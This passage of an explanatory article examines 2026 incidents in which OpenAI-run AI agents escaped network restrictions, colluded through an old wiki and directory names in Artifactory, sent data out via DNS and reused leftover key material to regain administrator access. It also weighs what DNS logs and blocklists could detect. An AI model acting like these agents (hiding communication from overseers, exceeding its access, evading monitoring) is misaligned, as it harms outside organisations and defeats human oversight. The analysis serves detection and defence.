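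Outside researchers identified some of the sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave his own agent the wiki's data and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases that OpenAI's agents had used. An online group he belongs to has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Other investigators matched usernames, timestamps and obscure research questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa. Some of the activity came from addresses associated with Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses.

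Almost all of this evidence was in the text of the pages. A supplier that looks only at DNS data would have missed it, because the lookups were for old wikis with nothing suspicious about their names or registration. The agents used these sites between May and July, and the first reports appeared in September, so a blocklist based on those reports would have come too late to stop any of this use. OpenAI could act sooner because it had the agents' own records. According to collusion.wiki, activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees discovered it.

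Engineers have brought proposals to the IETF for organisations to publish DNS records about their agents under their own domains, so that other agents can find them and learn how to connect. A company could use these records to permit connections only to the agents of known partners. The records would not produce a blocklist, because an unauthorised agent has no reason to publish one, and an agent without a record may simply belong to an organisation that has not published any.

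### What DNS logs can show

A resolver can log which client asked for which name and when, even if it blocks nothing. On a closed test network, this log could be more useful than a blocklist. If a sandbox needs only packages.lab.example, a single query for a link shortener is a reason to check what the agent is doing. On an office network, the same query is rarely worth investigating, because somebody probably clicked a link in a newsletter.

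Regularly timed queries are another possible sign. A script that checks for commands every five seconds makes 720 checks an hour. However, if the machine caches the site's address for 60 seconds, the resolver receives at most 60 queries an hour, and if the script keeps one connection open, the resolver may receive hardly any. At Hugging Face, these queries would have been for the company's own name, making them hard to tell apart from normal traffic.

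Logs would also have contained very little about the board in Artifactory. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, but they wrote the text in directory names, which the DNS never handles. An agent that posted a hundred messages could have made the same lookup as one that installed a single package. When an agent used the repository to reach outside sites, the lookups would have come from the repository, so an investigator would have had to match them with the repository's records to identify the agent.

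Logs are better for finding data hidden in DNS queries. *Swarm traces* reports that agents used DNS requests to send data out during the attack. OpenAI has begun adding more detection of abnormal DNS activity, according to Mediafax.

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, well before the attack, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In the September case, monitoring flagged the problem after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. Mediafax reports that OpenAI also misread some alerts, sometimes concluding that an agent hadn't reached the outside at all because it didn't get the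 information it was looking for. A DNS log could have corrected that mistake, because it records a successful lookup whether or not the agent learned anything from it.

### What remained after the agents stopped

Botnets can survive for years because they run on other people's machines. Agents that paid for their own servers and ran their own copies of a model might be equally hard to remove, but the reports on the 2026 incidents don't document any. The agents in those incidents depended on models that OpenAI ran, and Wijk and colleagues found that activity on the board fell sharply after many of the runs ended. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models mainly responsible, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

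OpenAI is still reviewing its records and has notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. More cases may emerge, but the evidence so far is of agents that escaped their network restrictions while still depending on their developer's computers. Stopping the model halts such agents faster and more completely than blocking any number of domain names.

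The links containing attack code that the agents left behind were still publicly available more than two months later. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. This worked whether or not the earlier agents were still running, because the files were in a place that later agents could reach, under a name that the network still had to resolve.
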